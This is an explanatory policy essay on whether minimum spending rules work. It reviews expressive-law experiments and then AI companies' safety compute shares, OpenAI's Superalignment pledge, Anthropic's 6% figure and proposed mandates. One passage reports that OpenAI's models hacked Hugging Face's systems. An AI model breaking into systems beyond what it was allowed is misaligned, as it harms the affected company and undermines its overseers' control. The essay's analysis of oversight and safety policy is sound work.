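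A law changes people's incentives directly, but people may also infer from it something that only lawmakers know. If lawmakers know how willing others are to contribute, a mild penalty is encouraging because it suggests that most people act without being forced, and Bénabou and Tirole conclude that the law should be softer than it otherwise would be. If lawmakers know how large the harm is, a harsh penalty is more motivating because it suggests that the harm is serious, and they conclude that the law should be tougher. Both conclusions hold only if incentives are costly to use. Otherwise lawmakers can set whatever incentive produces the behaviour they want.

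People seem to draw such inferences. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study by Galbiati and colleagues (2021) of Britain's first pandemic lockdown. After the government introduced the lockdown, many more people believed that others approved of these measures. That change in belief, rather than the weakly enforced rules, was associated with people moving around less.

The model is about the strength of an incentive, so applying it to the level of a spending minimum is an extrapolation. Managers would probably learn more about the danger from the required rate of spending, and more about other firms' willingness to deal with it from the penalty. A low minimum would then suggest that the danger is small or that a little spending is enough to deal with it. A high minimum with a light penalty would suggest that the danger is serious and that most firms already want to deal with it. Indian companies,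 though, had little reason to take their rule's light penalty as a sign that most firms were already willing, because it followed objections from business groups.

The reputation term suggests another way a low floor could reduce spending. If customers and journalists learn only whether a firm has met a 1% floor, a firm that spends 3% gains no more reputation than one that spends 1%. An experiment by Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) found that stigma jumps when someone breaks a law defined by a threshold, such as a speed limit. Such a jump would give a firm at 0.9% a strong reason to reach 1%. We can't infer from this finding whether people come to expect less when the threshold is lower. Researchers could test this by showing each group of participants a different legal minimum and asking what they would think of a firm that spent 2%.

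Publishing each firm's actual share should protect the reputation of high spenders, but it may not be enough. India's largest companies had to publish their spending, and the most generous still cut theirs.

### A number to agree on

*A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) gives a different reason why a law might work without a penalty. The law can make one outcome stand out, and economists call that outcome a *focal point*. If drivers have no custom about which side of the road to use, a government can create one by announcing "drive on the right". Each driver then expects the others to keep right and is safer doing the same.

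A stated minimum could work this way if each firm wanted to spend a lot on safety only when its rival did too. The table shows a firm's payoff in an invented example:

| | Rival spends a lot | Rival spends little |
|---|---|---|
| Firm spends a lot | 4 | 1 |
| Firm spends little | 3 | 3 |

If the firm thinks its rival will spend a lot with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 1 + 3*p* from spending a lot and 3 from spending little, so it should spend a lot if *p* is above two thirds. A high floor that raised its estimate of *p* from 50% to 75% would change its decision even without any penalty. A low floor could do the opposite if it led a firm that had expected its rival to spend a lot to expect only the minimum.

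The result changes if a firm can profit from its rival's spending. Suppose it earns 5 instead of 3 by spending little while the rival spends a lot. Spending little is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and stating a minimum can't change that. McAdams accepts that sanctions may be necessary in such cases. This is the situation behind the usual argument for a minimum, which is that competitors benefit from research they did not pay for. A minimum without enforcement is therefore least likely to work where the case for having one is strongest. It is more likely to work where firms share a reputation, because one firm's precautions are worth more if no other firm causes a scandal.

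People also ignore some numbers. In an example McAdams borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling, drivers will respect a centre line painted somewhat off centre, but not one that leaves a lane too narrow for a car. In an experiment McAdams describes, pairs of players could receive payoffs of 7 and 3, 5 and 5, or 3 and 7. When the experimenters recommended the same unequal split in all six rounds, more than half of the players stuck with the equal one. When the recommendation favoured each side in turn, all the players eventually followed it. Firms might likewise ignore an official 1% minimum if their established practice is to spend 3%, or a high minimum if they consider it unfair.

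A stated minimum can have some effect even if the number is poorly justified. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, used a game in which each player wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. Messages highlighting one outcome tended to produce it, even when a random mechanical process picked the message. A message from another participant worked significantly better than a random one only when the experimenters had chosen that participant on merit.

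### A stated minimum with weak incentives

*Behavioural Effects of Obligations* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2007) tested the effect of the stated minimum itself. In the experiment, 108 students in Siena, Italy, were put into groups of six, and each student received 20 tokens to keep or contribute to the group. Each contributed token returned 0.3 tokens to every member, so the group gained 1.8 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.3. The instructions required each player to contribute at least 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session, but players could still contribute any amount.

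Each player had a one-in-twelve chance of being checked, and a checked player lost 1.2 tokens for every token below the minimum and gained 1.2 for every token above it. On average, this raised the return on each token contributed by 0.1, to 0.4 tokens. Since contributing a token returned less than the token itself, a selfish player would contribute nothing under any of the three minimums. The return was the same in all three sessions, which differed only in the stated minimum.

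After contributing, players filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. They also guessed what the others had given.

| Average number of tokens | No minimum | Minimum of 4 | Minimum of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed | 8.30 | 9.36 | 15.05 |
| Expected from others | 9.44 | 8.69 | 14.67 |
| Would give, averaged over all possible contributions by others | 7.81 | 10.31 | 12.62 |

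The high minimum raised contributions by 81%, although giving more still cost players money. Many players gave between 16 and 18 tokens. Contributions can therefore bunch even when the penalty is too weak to explain it.

The low minimum had no significant effect on what players gave or expected from others. Players who would otherwise have given 8 tokens don't appear to have taken 4 as enough, since the average contribution rose slightly and contributions were no more concentrated than without a minimum. Players facing the low minimum were also significantly more willing to match generous contributions by others (last row of the table), perhaps because any stated requirement reminded them that they were supposed to contribute.

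This is some evidence against levelling down, but the experiment was not well suited to detecting it. Each minimum had only one session of 36 students, and the statistical tests compared six group averages per session, so they could have missed a moderate fall among generous players. The reward for exceeding the minimum is a bigger problem, because it showed players that giving more than 4 tokens was welcome. Most spending floors offer no such reward, so managers have more reason to think the minimum is enough.

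The effect of a stated number seems to fade. Galbiati and Vertova (2008), in *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games*, had players repeat a similar game. Higher minimums again produced higher contributions and affected how fast they declined, but did not stop the decline. When the experimenters unexpectedly raised the minimum, contributions recovered for a while. When they lowered it, contributions kept falling with no obvious extra drop, although a small one would be hard to detect during the existing decline.

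Galbiati and Vertova reached a more optimistic conclusion in their later paper, *How laws affect behavior* (2014). Requesting a contribution had a sizeable effect even without incentives, and adding incentives too weak to make contributing profitable helped keep contributions high. The request and the incentives thus strengthened each other, which makes it harder to divide a law's effect between threshold and signal. Suppose a request alone raises contributions by 2 tokens, weak incentives alone raise them by 1, and the two together raise them by 5. The extra 2 tokens come from the combination, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

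The base used to calculate a minimum may also affect whether people accept it as a norm. In *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision*, Keser and colleagues gave players different amounts of money. The minimum contribution was the same sum for everyone, the same share of each player's money, or a share that rose with wealth. They found that these minimums acted as norms. In earlier experiments, players had tended to give equal shares of what they had. A minimum set as a share of revenue fits that idea of fairness better than a fixed sum or China's safety rule for chemical firms, which requires small firms to spend a larger share than large ones.

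### A minimum that one person imposes on another

Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) is the best-known evidence that a low minimum can backfire. An "agent" received 120 points and could give some to a "principal", who got two points for every point the agent gave up. The principal could either trust the agent or impose a minimum, which the agent could not go below. Depending on the treatment, the minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points. Agents stated what they would give in either case:

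| Minimum available to the principal | Average given when trusted | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. The 5-point minimum cut average giving by half, because selfish agents had to give only a little more, while generous agents gave much less. The 20-point minimum forced selfish agents to give enough to outweigh the generous agents' reductions. The earlier example of three firms shows the same pattern, with a 1% floor reducing total spending and a 2% floor raising it.

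Most agents who gave less, however, said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. They did not say that 5 points was the normal amount. This matters for policy because a higher minimum might correct a norm that is too low, but it would not make firms feel trusted.

A law may also seem less insulting than a principal's decision. When Falk and Kosfeld imposed the 10-point minimum themselves, agents gave more than they did when a principal chose it. A legislature that sets one floor for a whole industry is more like the experimenters than the principal. If the law covers only a few companies, though, their managers may well take it personally.

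*Hidden Costs of Control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the 5-point and 10-point treatments four times with different groups of students and found weaker effects. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum. The halving of contributions in the original experiment is therefore a poor guide to the likely size of the effect.

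Who introduces a rule can also change what people learn about each other. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Tyran and Feld (2006) in which a penalty too small to deter selfish players had no effect when the experimenters imposed it. When the players voted for it, contributions rose significantly, largely because the votes led players to expect more from one another. Bénabou and Tirole also describe an experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2013) in which a third party who had watched earlier play could introduce a substantial penalty. Players who had worked hard took this as a sign that their partners had not, and worked less. The same penalty raised effort when the experimenters imposed it. A spending minimum that firms had asked for might therefore encourage careful firms, while one adopted after an inspection of the industry might discourage them by revealing how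 little their competitors spend.

### What happens after a fine or a minimum ends

Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) tested a small penalty for breaking an existing rule at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who picked up their children more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled at those centres but did not rise at the four without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, lateness stayed high.

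Parents may have stopped feeling guilty because they were now paying for the extra time. Or they may have worried about what the staff would do, and then learned from the small fine that the consequences were mild. Either way, the study is about a low penalty rather than a low minimum, because the closing time did not change. Ten centres in one city are also a small sample, since parents at the same centre can influence each other.

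A pay-or-spend levy could have the same effect on a firm that trained its workers out of a sense of duty. Training fell among the employers Quebec exempted in 2015, which suggests that this was not the main response there, but the levy was also a much stronger incentive than the day-care fine.

A temporary minimum can have a lasting effect in the opposite direction. Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006), in *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages*, introduced a minimum wage in a laboratory labour market and later removed it. The minimum raised the lowest wage workers would accept, and much of this increase remained after its removal. Workers seem to have used the official number to judge what was fair. In both studies, behaviour did not return to its old level when the rule ended, so repealing a law can be a misleading test of what it did while in force.

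### From students and parents to firms

A student who contributes 16 tokens gives up some of her own money, perhaps to avoid feeling selfish, whereas a manager who proposes a safety budget spends the company's money and has to defend the amount to colleagues. Charness and Sutter's *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012), a review of laboratory research, found that groups usually act more selfishly than individuals, so a budget committee is likely to respond less to an unenforced minimum than the students in Siena did. Competition should also weaken the response, because a firm that spends heavily out of goodwill may lose business to one that does not.

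But committees may also make companies more likely to cut their spending towards the minimum. Once the law requires 1%, a finance director can ask why the company spends 3%, and whoever defends the budget has to justify the difference. Participants in these experiments did not have to justify their contributions to colleagues. This may help to explain why India's most generous companies cut back, while Galbiati and Vertova's students did not reduce their contributions towards the stated minimum of 4 tokens.

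Firms also know more about where a number came from than students, who have little to go on except the instructions. Firms lobby over the rate, read the drafts and know which figure the legislature gave up. If the legislature cuts a proposed floor from 5% to 1%, firms learn more about the industry's political strength than about how much safety work is enough.

Bénabou and Tirole's model also requires lawmakers to know something that the people they regulate do not. A parent may reasonably suppose that a day-care centre knows better how much lateness disrupts its work. An AI developer usually knows more than a legislature about how dangerous its own systems are, so it would learn little about the danger from a spending floor. It knows much less about what its competitors spend, so a floor based on figures the government had collected from every developer would give it new information. Developers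 that found they were spending more than their competitors might then spend less.

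## Voluntary safety shares at AI companies

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing capacity to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. No law required the promise, and OpenAI faced no penalty for breaking it, so any effect had to come from what the promise conveyed to staff, recruits, rivals and the public. Unlike a legislature's signal, this one came from the company itself, which also chose the share.

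### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment research. The company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI. "Compute" means computing capacity, chiefly the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

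This wording limited the pledge to a share of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but set no schedule for providing it. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn's (2024) investigation for Fortune magazine, the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" when it reported the pledge, so its readers could easily have expected the team to get a fifth of all the computing capacity OpenAI acquired over the four years.

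These readings differ enormously if capacity grows. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and doubled its capacity every year, a rate invented for the illustration:

| Reading of the pledge | Share of capacity, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of current capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 300 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80 |
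| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 20 |

The most generous reading requires fifteen times as much computing as the two weakest. Even a commitment of 20 units every year amounts to 2.5% of capacity by the end, though it sounds like 20%.

Actual growth can be faster than this. Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If it had promised safety work 20% of the earlier amount, it would have owed $466 million per half-year, or 5.2% of its spending in the first half of 2026. At that growth rate, the share promised to safety falls by about three quarters in a year if the promise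 is based on a fixed amount. However, spending is only a rough guide to computing capacity, and Anthropic grew unusually fast.

A shrinking share could still be sensible if the company did the work early. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing between safety research, customers and research that makes its models more capable. Safety knowledge gained early reduces every later risk, so safety's share should usually start high relative to customers' and then fall. In his main scenario, which assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, a constant safety share of about 15%, taken partly from customers, lowers that chance to 58%. Taking more from customers early and less later, with the same total loss to them, lowers it to 51%. The probabilities are assumptions, but the argument about timing counts against any reading of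 OpenAI's pledge that leaves most of the work to the fourth year.

### The end of the Superalignment team

The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would merge the team into its broader research.

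Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It had to rely on the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. Without Sutskever, according to the sources, the team had nobody with enough influence to win arguments over chips.

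OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, said that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Their reply, as Kahn reports it, did not address the 20%. When American senators asked in 2024 whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, the company answered that it had committed at least 20% of the resources it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". This wording widened the eligible spending to include work such as testing a chatbot before release, which would hardly have counted as research on controlling superintelligence.

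The sources were anonymous, and some may have resented how the company treated them. They also had reason to be careful, because former employees who criticised OpenAI could lose their equity under its exit agreements. The sources agreed on the main point, and Leike complained publicly, which makes it very likely that the team got much less than it expected.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. It pledged the capacity to the problem rather than to the team, and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so work elsewhere in the company might count. The four years also run until July 2027. If the pledge is read as allowing OpenAI to leave most of the capacity to the fourth year, the company could disband the team in the first year without missing a deadline.

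daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of an investigation by the New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1% to 2% of compute. The summary does not specify whether this means the capacity of July 2023 or what OpenAI had later. On the first meaning, the team received less than even 5% a year would have given it, and only the back-loaded reading fits.

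### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

Anthropic has published a measured safety share rather than promising one. In September 2026, it proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers report how much of their research AI carries out, how well they oversee AI agents and how they allocate computing capacity. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the computing capacity Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out.

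The result depends heavily on how Anthropic classified its work. Soni reports that the company counted computing as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, which makes the 6% a cautious figure. If another 10% of research computing served both purposes, splitting it evenly would raise the safety share to 11%, and counting it all as safety would raise it to 16%, without any additional safety research. Gan notes that the labels were "best-effort". A single week may also be unusual, because starting a large training run can sharply reduce a company's safety share that week.

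Measuring computing also leaves out some safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges some safety research relies more on people than on chips. A staff count would include that research, but it would have the same problem with researchers whose work serves both purposes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, puts Anthropic's total staff in September 2026 at about 5,300, but the number who work on safety can't be determined from that total.

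As with OpenAI's pledge, some readers may have misunderstood what the percentage is a share of. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to safety, but the 6% is a share of research computing, which excludes the capacity that serves customers. Gan cites an estimate that research and development took about 60% of Anthropic's computing spending in 2025. If that still held in July 2026, 6% of research computing would be about 3.6% of its total computing.

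Safety's share of research computing can also stay constant while its share of the company's total computing falls. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. If OpenAI had given 6% of research computing to safety in both years, safety's share of all its computing would have fallen from 4.5% to 3%.

Safety shares are not a reliable way to rank developers. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no standard method for measuring them, so a rival that reported 10% might be doing more safety research than Anthropic or might only be counting mixed work differently. Dollar spending doesn't allow a reliable ranking either. According to The Indian Express's *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus for its stock sale.

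### A single pool of computing capacity

In the prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October 2026, quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes its computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Fungible here means that the same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model at night. Anthropic also plans and assesses this capacity "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

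An outsider therefore cannot find the safety share by counting chips or reading the company's accounts. Someone has to label each computing job and add up the results, as Anthropic did for its week in July. Changing a job's label from capability to safety would not change the developer's published computing costs.

A shared pool also makes it hard to know whether money for safety pays for additional safety work. Suppose a donor gives a developer 1,000 chips for safety research. The developer could use them for safety projects it had already planned and move 1,000 of its own chips to capability research. Even if the donor confirmed that every donated chip was used for safety work, the total amount of safety work would not have increased.

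On the other hand, a company with such a pool can move capacity to safety quickly if it wants to. The chips are not perfectly interchangeable, since Anthropic warns that leased or dedicated infrastructure may not suit its needs well, but the main obstacle is competing demand for them. Anthropic states that demand for computing has usually exceeded its capacity, and the draft prospectus warned that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers. A paying customer or another research team probably wanted each chip that goes to safety. The same competition may explain why OpenAI's managers kept refusing the Superalignment team's requests, although Kahn does not report their reasons.

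### Promises after the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI discovered that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and paused some training. A pause can raise a developer's safety share without any extra safety work. If a developer uses 94 units of research computing for capability and 6 for safety, its safety share is 6%. If it then leaves 40 of the capability units idle, safety accounts for 6 of the 60 units still in use, and the share rises to 10%.

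The promises that followed dealt mostly with oversight. OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which they will monitor their models, have independent auditors assess their controls and set up board committees to oversee the results. The accord sets no amount of computing for safety research, as Gan points out, and neither do the other two promises.

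Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for the industry to slow down and use the extra time for safety research. That could shift far more capacity to safety than a pledge of a few per cent, but it depends on competitors. Anthropic will go ahead with the evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus.

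The evaluators could make Anthropic's safety share much easier to check, because Anthropic expects them to monitor measures such as how it allocates computing. They could draw a random sample of jobs, classify the work themselves and compare their answers with the company's labels. The value of this check would depend largely on whether they could choose which weeks to examine and publish results that Anthropic disliked. They would also have no target to check the share against, so they could report a fall from 6% to 3%, but Anthropic would have broken no promise.

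### Effects on allocation, recruitment and rivals

OpenAI's pledge seems to have had little effect on how the company allocated its chips. The team received some, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. It might have received less without the pledge, but Kahn's account does not give the earlier allocation for comparison. The sources describe quarterly budgets and refused requests, which suggests that the team had to compete for capacity much as it would have anyway.

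The effect on recruitment is less clear. The announcement was also a job advertisement, and a large computing budget attracts researchers who need chips for their experiments. Leike said that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But he said that most of OpenAI's existing alignment team had joined the new one, so much of its initial staff already worked at the company. In the few months up to May 2024, at least six other safety researchers left OpenAI. The shortage of chips and the fight over Altman's dismissal may both have contributed. One of these researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the company's leaders.

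There is little sign that the pledge changed what rivals did. Anthropic's figure of 6% is the closest to a response, but it came three years later, and Anthropic presented it as information for the debate over slowing AI development. Rivals may even have learned that a company can announce a large safety share, attract favourable attention and lose only trust when it fails to deliver.

A legal minimum with weak penalties would not necessarily fail in the same way. Indian companies also faced little threat of punishment during the comply-or-explain years, yet most of those below 2% raised their spending. They had a fixed formula and had to publish the result every year, whereas OpenAI's staff could not work out what they were owed, and the public had no regular report to compare with the promise.

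## Proposals to require AI developers to spend a minimum share on safety

Since 2023, researchers and a California state senator have proposed requiring AI companies to devote a minimum share of their resources to safety work. The proposals differ in what the share is a percentage of, and only one explains in any detail how anyone would check compliance.

### Three proposals

In October 2023 a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind today's AI systems, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend far more on safety. According to Gan's summary, they wanted at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Science* published a revised version of the call in 2024. It was an appeal rather than a draft law, so it included no auditor or penalty. "Ethical use" could also cover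 work that has little to do with catastrophic accidents, such as checking a hiring tool for bias.

The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, made a more detailed proposal in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about slowing AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring each developer to use at least 70% of its computing capacity to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which would leave no more than 5% for making its models more capable. A developer could also donate computing to outside safety nonprofits to meet the 25%.

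The group developed the proposal in about a week and calls it tentative. The proposal would phase in the safety minimum, starting at about 5%, where little would be lost even if developers spent the whole amount on capability research. Officials would adjust the publication rules until the work produced safety progress without much capability progress before raising the minimum. The group wants the government to pilot a minimum of 5% to 20% now. It is confident that strong restrictions are worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, and its members' median forecasts for that are between 2027 and 2030.

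The customer minimum lets companies keep earning money while they do less research. But a customer could generate training data with a developer's model and sell it back, so the AI Futures Project would bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check both minimums. The AI Futures Project doesn't set a penalty, but it suggests that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to check how companies divide their computing if penalties were harsh enough.

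In October 2026 California state senator Josh Becker announced a Frontier AI Safety Act. It would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. The report gives no percentage or bill number and does not specify whether "research" means money, staff or computing.

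It is also unclear whether Becker has filed the bill. KALW's headline says he is about to introduce it, but the article says he already has. He probably had not filed it by late October, because the legislature was out of session. Leathley (2026) reported at that time, in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, that lawmakers planned to introduce a package of AI bills when they returned.

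The state government's own plans do not seem to include a minimum spending share. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend safety measures by 16 November. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists the order's topics as independent verification, auditors inside companies, emergency shutdown and incident reporting. California published the recommendations on 18 November. Varona's (2026) summary mentions safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, but no spending share. The summary is not a complete list, so the recommendations could still include one.

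California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also require independent audits, according to *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan's office. Neither sets a minimum for spending on safety.

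If Becker's bill passed in 2027, it would normally apply from 2028, because new California laws usually start the following January and an earlier start for an ordinary bill requires a two-thirds vote. Moses expects the federal government to resist any binding state requirement. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and before the election neither candidate to succeed him would commit to his proposals for outside evaluations and emergency shutdown, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026). A law like Becker's would need auditors, and another recent law requires the state to set criteria for government-approved ones by May 2027, though developers don't have to hire them.

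| | Bengio, Hinton and others | AI Futures Project | Becker's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | At least one third | About 5% at first, then 25% | A percentage, not reported |
| Base | AI research and development budget | All computing capacity | Research, not defined in the report |
| Eligible work | Safety and ethical use | Published safety research, or computing donated to safety nonprofits | Safety, not defined in the report |
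| Verification | None specified | Auditors inside companies, publication | Public reports, independent verification |
| Sanction | None | Left open | Not reported |

The percentages are hard to compare because they are shares of different totals. Suppose a developer uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Safety then gets 5% of all computing but 9% of research computing. If the developer gave safety a third of its research computing, that would be 18% of the total. The AI Futures Project's full proposal is far more demanding, although its percentage is smaller, because it would give safety 25% of all computing and shrink capability research to 5%. Safety would then get 83% of research computing.

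### What would count as safety research

Under a training law, officials can check whether a course had a teacher and a written programme. No similar test separates safety research from capability research, because one project often serves both purposes. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it less likely to help with a crime and more useful to paying customers. Testing whether a model can break into computers helps the developer identify a danger, but engineers can also use the test to improve the model's programming ability.

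A law could define safety research by its purpose and count any project meant to reduce the risk of serious harm. This definition is easy to write, but a company could describe a lot of ordinary product work that way, and an official who knows less about the project would struggle to dispute it. OpenAI showed how broad a definition can become when it told senators that its 20% pledge covered "AI safety" in general.

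A list of approved fields would be more predictable. It might include interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its answers), tests for dangerous abilities, and methods for monitoring AI agents. But a new line of research would not count until officials updated the list. Developers would therefore have the same reason to choose an approved test over an unusual new idea as South Korea's builders had to avoid unlisted safety equipment.

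The definition closest to a legislature's aim would count a project only if it reduced risk on balance, counting any risk from capabilities it added. It may take years to find out whether a project did so, but the developer has to know by the end of the year whether it has complied.

Any of these definitions also needs a rule for mixed work. Anthropic's cautious rule for its 6% estimate put it at little disadvantage, because it had no minimum to meet. A developer with a minimum to meet would prefer to count mixed work as safety, and could do so unless the statute settled the question.

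The AI Futures Project tries to avoid defining safety research. Its proposal would normally require developers to publish the code and results of everything they ran on the computing set aside for safety. If a developer used that computing for capability research, it would pay for the computing and its competitors would share the benefit. An auditor would then mainly have to check that the developer had published the work, which is much easier than judging what the work was for.

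Publication would weaken the incentive to relabel but not remove it. A floor forces the developer to spend the computing on published work of some kind, so it would pay for the computing whether it chose safety or capability research. Suppose a published safety project would be worth $1 million to a developer, and a new training method would be worth $15 million if kept secret but only $4 million if published. The developer would keep the method secret if it could. But if it has already used up its allowance for secret research, it would rather publish the method than do the safety project. The market leader might still decline to publish, because that would help rivals catch up, but a developer that was behind would have less to lose.

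The exceptions to publication would let developers withhold approved parts of their code, such as anything that revealed a model's design, and ask auditors to let them withhold more. Capability research tied closely to a company's own design is hard for rivals to copy, so companies would have most to gain from using an exception to withhold this kind of work. The AI Futures Project proposes giving auditors the full records and telling them to make sure that any capability progress is made public. However, if publication rules were stricter, companies might run their safety experiments on old or simplified models to avoid revealing how the current ones work, and the results would then be less useful for making the current ones safe.

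Alternatively, the AI Futures Project suggests letting developers keep the research private. Auditors would confirm that it was safety research and estimate how much the company gained from any capability discoveries, and officials would adjust the required minimum accordingly. This would suit research that is dangerous to publish, but it would require the kind of judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

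The customer minimum is easier to verify. Gan cites research suggesting that outsiders can measure computing capacity and that cloud providers can tell whether a job trains a model or serves users. Neither method shows whether a training job was for safety.

### Which use of computing pays for safety

A safety minimum forces a developer to take computing power from other uses. Gan's model covers which uses lose it, as well as the timing of safety work. In the model's baseline, 50% of computing power goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. The baseline developer takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything, and its total computing power doubles every six months.

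Safety research in the model adds to a stock of knowledge that makes all later stages of development less dangerous. If *s* is the percentage of computing that goes to safety, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to

½ + ½√(*s*/5).

The first half is what the developer learns without dedicated computing, for example by studying models already in use. The second half has diminishing returns. Raising safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about 21%, and raising it from 5% to 25% does so by about 62%.

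Danger comes both from operating a powerful model and from each step to a more powerful one. Gan multiplies both dangers by e⁻ˢ, where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and sums the results over the whole period to get a total *H*. The probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is then 1 − e⁻ᴴ.

In the simulation, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% with more of the safety work done early, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14% for the same loss.

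These results follow from assumed risks and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is. In both cases the policy cuts *H* by roughly half, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15, so the size of the fall in probability depends largely on the risk Gan starts with. Gan also assumes a value for safety research. The AI Futures Project had guessed, as an example, that a system of risk limits could reduce a 75% risk to about 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. If a year's pause would achieve much less, the estimated benefit of a safety minimum would also be much smaller.

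The model is more useful for showing why it matters whether computing for safety comes from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get now but doesn't delay any new model, whereas taking it from capability research delays every later advance and so gives safety researchers more time before each one. At the allocation Gan examines, a unit of safety computing therefore reduces total danger by 25% more if it is taken from capability research than if it is taken from customers.

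But the delay also has a cost for customers. They wait longer for better models, and for the computing that capability research no longer needs once development is finished. How much this second delay costs depends on whether those chips can serve customers:

| Chips freed when development ends | Danger removed per unit of lost services, if customers give up computing | If capability research gives up computing |
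|---|---|---|
| All can serve customers | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| None can serve customers | 0.084 | 0.111 |

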